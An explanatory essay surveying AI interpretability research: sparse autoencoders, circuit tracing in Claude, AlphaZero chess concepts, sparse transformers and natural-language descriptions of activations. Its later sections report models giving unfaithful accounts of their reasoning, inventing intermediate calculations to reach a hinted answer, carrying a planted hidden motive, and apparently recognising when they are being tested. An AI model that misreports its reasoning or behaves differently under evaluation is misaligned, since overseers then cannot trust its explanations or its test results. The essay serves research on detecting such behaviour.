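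The penalty on strength also makes the autoencoder slightly underestimate how strong a feature is. Suppose the penalty for a bad reconstruction is the squared difference, and each unit of strength adds 0.1. For the French text, the total penalty at strength *z* is (1 − *z*)² + 0.1*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 0.95 rather than 1. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reduced this error by having the network compute separately whether a feature is present and how strong it is.

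Training produces unnamed directions, so researchers label each one based on the passages that activate it most, as they do with single units, or have another language model do it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. He thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3% of them. The count depends partly on how many directions researchers choose to include before training starts.

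A label can fit the passages and still be wrong about what the model does with the feature. Researchers check by adding or subtracting the feature's direction in the activations while the model runs and seeing how the output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This confirms that the feature affects what the model writes about, but doesn't show what produces the feature or which later steps use it.

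### Tracing a single answer

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, tried to follow those steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder, with 30 million features, to imitate what the model's units compute in each layer. For a given prompt, they worked out how much each active feature raised or lowered the later ones, removed the weak links and grouped similar features by hand. This gave them an attribution graph, a diagram of the route from prompt to answer. The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers tested it by changing features in Claude itself.

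In one example, Claude correctly completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, the Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to produce Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. They then replaced the Texas features with California ones, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento", which a memorized link between Dallas and Austin could not have produced. The graph also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude used both the two-step route and the shortcut.

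The researchers also gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and Claude wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the next line ended with the inserted word 70% of the time. However, they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, either because their tool missed some or because Claude doesn't always plan.

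Claude used a stranger method to add 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another worked out the last digit, using a rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The number ending in 5 closest to 92 is 95. The same rule was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960. The correct year is 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in the rule for two numbers ending in 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead. This is good evidence that Claude had learned a reusable piece of arithmetic and not just a list of sums.

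Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged this themselves, and the examples they published are successes. Even in those, they explained only a small fraction of what the model did. Their imitation of the model doesn't cover its attention heads, so they took the heads' behavior as given. When one prompt asked in French for the opposite of "small", the graph missed a crucial step that ran through attention.

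The work is also slow. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a person needs a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words, while newer models may write thousands of words before they answer. Two months later, the company released the software so that outsiders could trace models whose weights are public (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

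### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Games offer a different test of whether people can understand a network, since strong players can study its ideas without following its calculations. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023, published in a journal in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that corresponded to a way of choosing moves. They kept the ones that a weaker network could learn from examples and that were not already present in human games.

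Four top grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions and moved on to new positions. All four improved. The sample was small, and some of the gain could have come from practice with the format. The grandmasters were also scored on finding AlphaZero's move, so the test didn't show whether they would win more games.

Still, the study is relevant to the episode's use of AlphaGo because it is evidence against Samuel's suggestion that a system stronger than people may be opaque almost by nature, at least in a game where an expert can play out a suggested move and see where it leads. The grandmasters learned from examples of good moves rather than from a definition of one. This understanding helps a person play, but it wouldn't let an engineer list the conditions under which AlphaZero makes a mistake.

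### Asking the model for its reasons

A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, so researchers can't rely on asking it, though that would be much less work. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. The graph of its computation did not show that method. Claude had learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it had learned to add through adjustments to its weights that gave correct sums, and nothing in training made its explanation match its method.

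Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, look more promising because the working can affect the answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues gave such models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, almost certainly because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in 39%.

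Hints are artificial, but other tests also suggest that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, describes experiments on earlier Claude models in which researchers cut the reasoning short, reworded it or added mistakes. If spoiling the reasoning doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The results varied with the model and the task. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for inconsistencies such as a model defending the same answer to two contradictory questions. Reasoning models did better than others but were still not entirely faithful.

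Circuit tracing sometimes lets researchers compare the steps a model writes with the steps it takes internally. When Claude solved a problem that required the square root of 0.64, Anthropic found features for the square root of 64, as its written steps implied. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. Given a hint about the final answer, it worked backwards and made up an intermediate result that would lead there. The missing calculation is weaker evidence of a mismatch than the backwards reasoning, because circuit tracing misses most of what happens inside a model and could have missed the calculation.

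### Three laboratories, three bets

In April 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years interpretability would work like an MRI scan, revealing most of a model's problems, including any tendency to deceive. Anthropic's goal was to detect most problems reliably by 2027. As early evidence, he cited an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some using interpretability tools. His main worry was running out of time, because he thought extremely powerful systems might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

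Google DeepMind's interpretability team had grown less hopeful about the main tool, sparse autoencoders. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether these could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised with tricks that had not appeared in training. They compared them with a linear probe, a simpler version of the probe from the Othello study. The probe was almost perfect, even on the new tricks. A detector based on the autoencoder's best single feature couldn't fit the training examples. Detectors using about 20 features could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new tricks. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority.

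An autoencoder may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what a researcher already has examples of. Smith and colleagues found their autoencoder useful for this because it exposed accidental formatting differences between their harmful and harmless examples. They also acknowledged that the model might have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, which shares some authors with their work, also found that autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simpler methods, even for spotting flaws in data.

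In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data built from features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of them. Artificial data may not resemble a language model's activations, but the result makes it hard to assume that the features in a published list are the model's own concepts.

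By December 2025, the Google DeepMind team had given up full reverse-engineering as its main aim. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a turn towards working on specific safety problems and judging progress by measurable results.

OpenAI's researchers tried the other approach Bowman had described, building networks that people can read from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each unit had few connections to follow. The researchers then removed everything a model didn't need for a particular task. What remained was about 16 times smaller than what remained in ordinary networks with the same loss.

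They could trace one of these circuits completely. In Python, a piece of text that opens with a single or double quotation mark must close with the same kind. One unit in the model detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first unit to locate the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark. The circuit has nine connections. The model could still do the task when the researchers disabled the rest of the network, but it did badly when they disabled only the circuit.

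Another circuit let them predict a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averaged a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed in the same way. This result meets the demand that an explanation predict behavior on new inputs, and does so more clearly than most results on commercial models.

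Gao and colleagues say that sparse networks are extremely inefficient and unlikely ever to match the best models. They spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because the circuits looked simple. They also trained sparse networks to imitate ordinary ones, with preliminary success. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that many single weights in sparse networks have a meaning a person can state, but that this is not true of ordinary networks.

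### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced a method that describes activations in sentences instead of lists of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which starts with two copies of the model under study. One copy receives a set of activations and writes a description. The other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that help the second. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activations and 1 means rebuilding them perfectly.

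The researchers used it to repeat the rhyming experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than the one Lindsey and colleagues studied. At the line break, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own activations. About half the time, this changed the rhyme as intended, mostly to "mouse" or "house". The planning result therefore holds in a second model and with a different method, although the control is far from precise.

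The method has also helped engineers fix a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, which led the researchers to training examples that paired English questions with foreign-language answers. Bowman had complained in 2023 that developers could correct a model only by trial and error, but in this case the descriptions helped them work out where to look.

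Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, which was to identify a model's hidden motive. Researchers had trained the model to have a motive that caused dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An automated investigator with access to the descriptions, but not to the training data, identified the motive 12% to 15% of the time. With other interpretability tools, it succeeded less than 3% of the time. That is a large improvement, but it is still far from the reliable detection that Anthropic wanted by 2027.

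The descriptions also suggested that Claude recognized it was taking a test on 26% of the problems in a popular programming benchmark, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. If so, developers can't assume that a model behaves the same way in use as in their tests. But the descriptions can be wrong. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text Claude was reading. Training rewards descriptions that help rebuild the activations, even if parts of them are false. The system that writes them is also a language model that nobody can fully explain. Anthropic's researchers look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other means.

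### Were the networks readable all along?

The most optimistic claim of 2026 came from Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire who had helped develop the study of individual units at OpenAI. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition, and that most units make sense without a sparse autoencoder. One famous unit in an image-recognition network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata's new explanation is that it detects a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting.

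Cammarata thinks a unit in a language model often starts with one job and gains related ones. His example is a unit that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished unit might mistake its jobs for a random mixture. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model with public weights, he and his colleagues estimated that about 90% of units had one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% had two related jobs. A project he started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of units interpretable in an older model.

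Cammarata acknowledges that the new figure depends heavily on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations count, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that it was little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or working with it, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

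Cammarata's 90% and Hilton's 0.01% can both be roughly right, because labeling a unit falls far short of explaining what the network does with it. Someone could know that one unit responds to the *Titanic* and another to boats, and still be unable to work out how millions of such signals combine to produce the next word. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of units matter. He and his colleagues plan to publish technical results on current language models.
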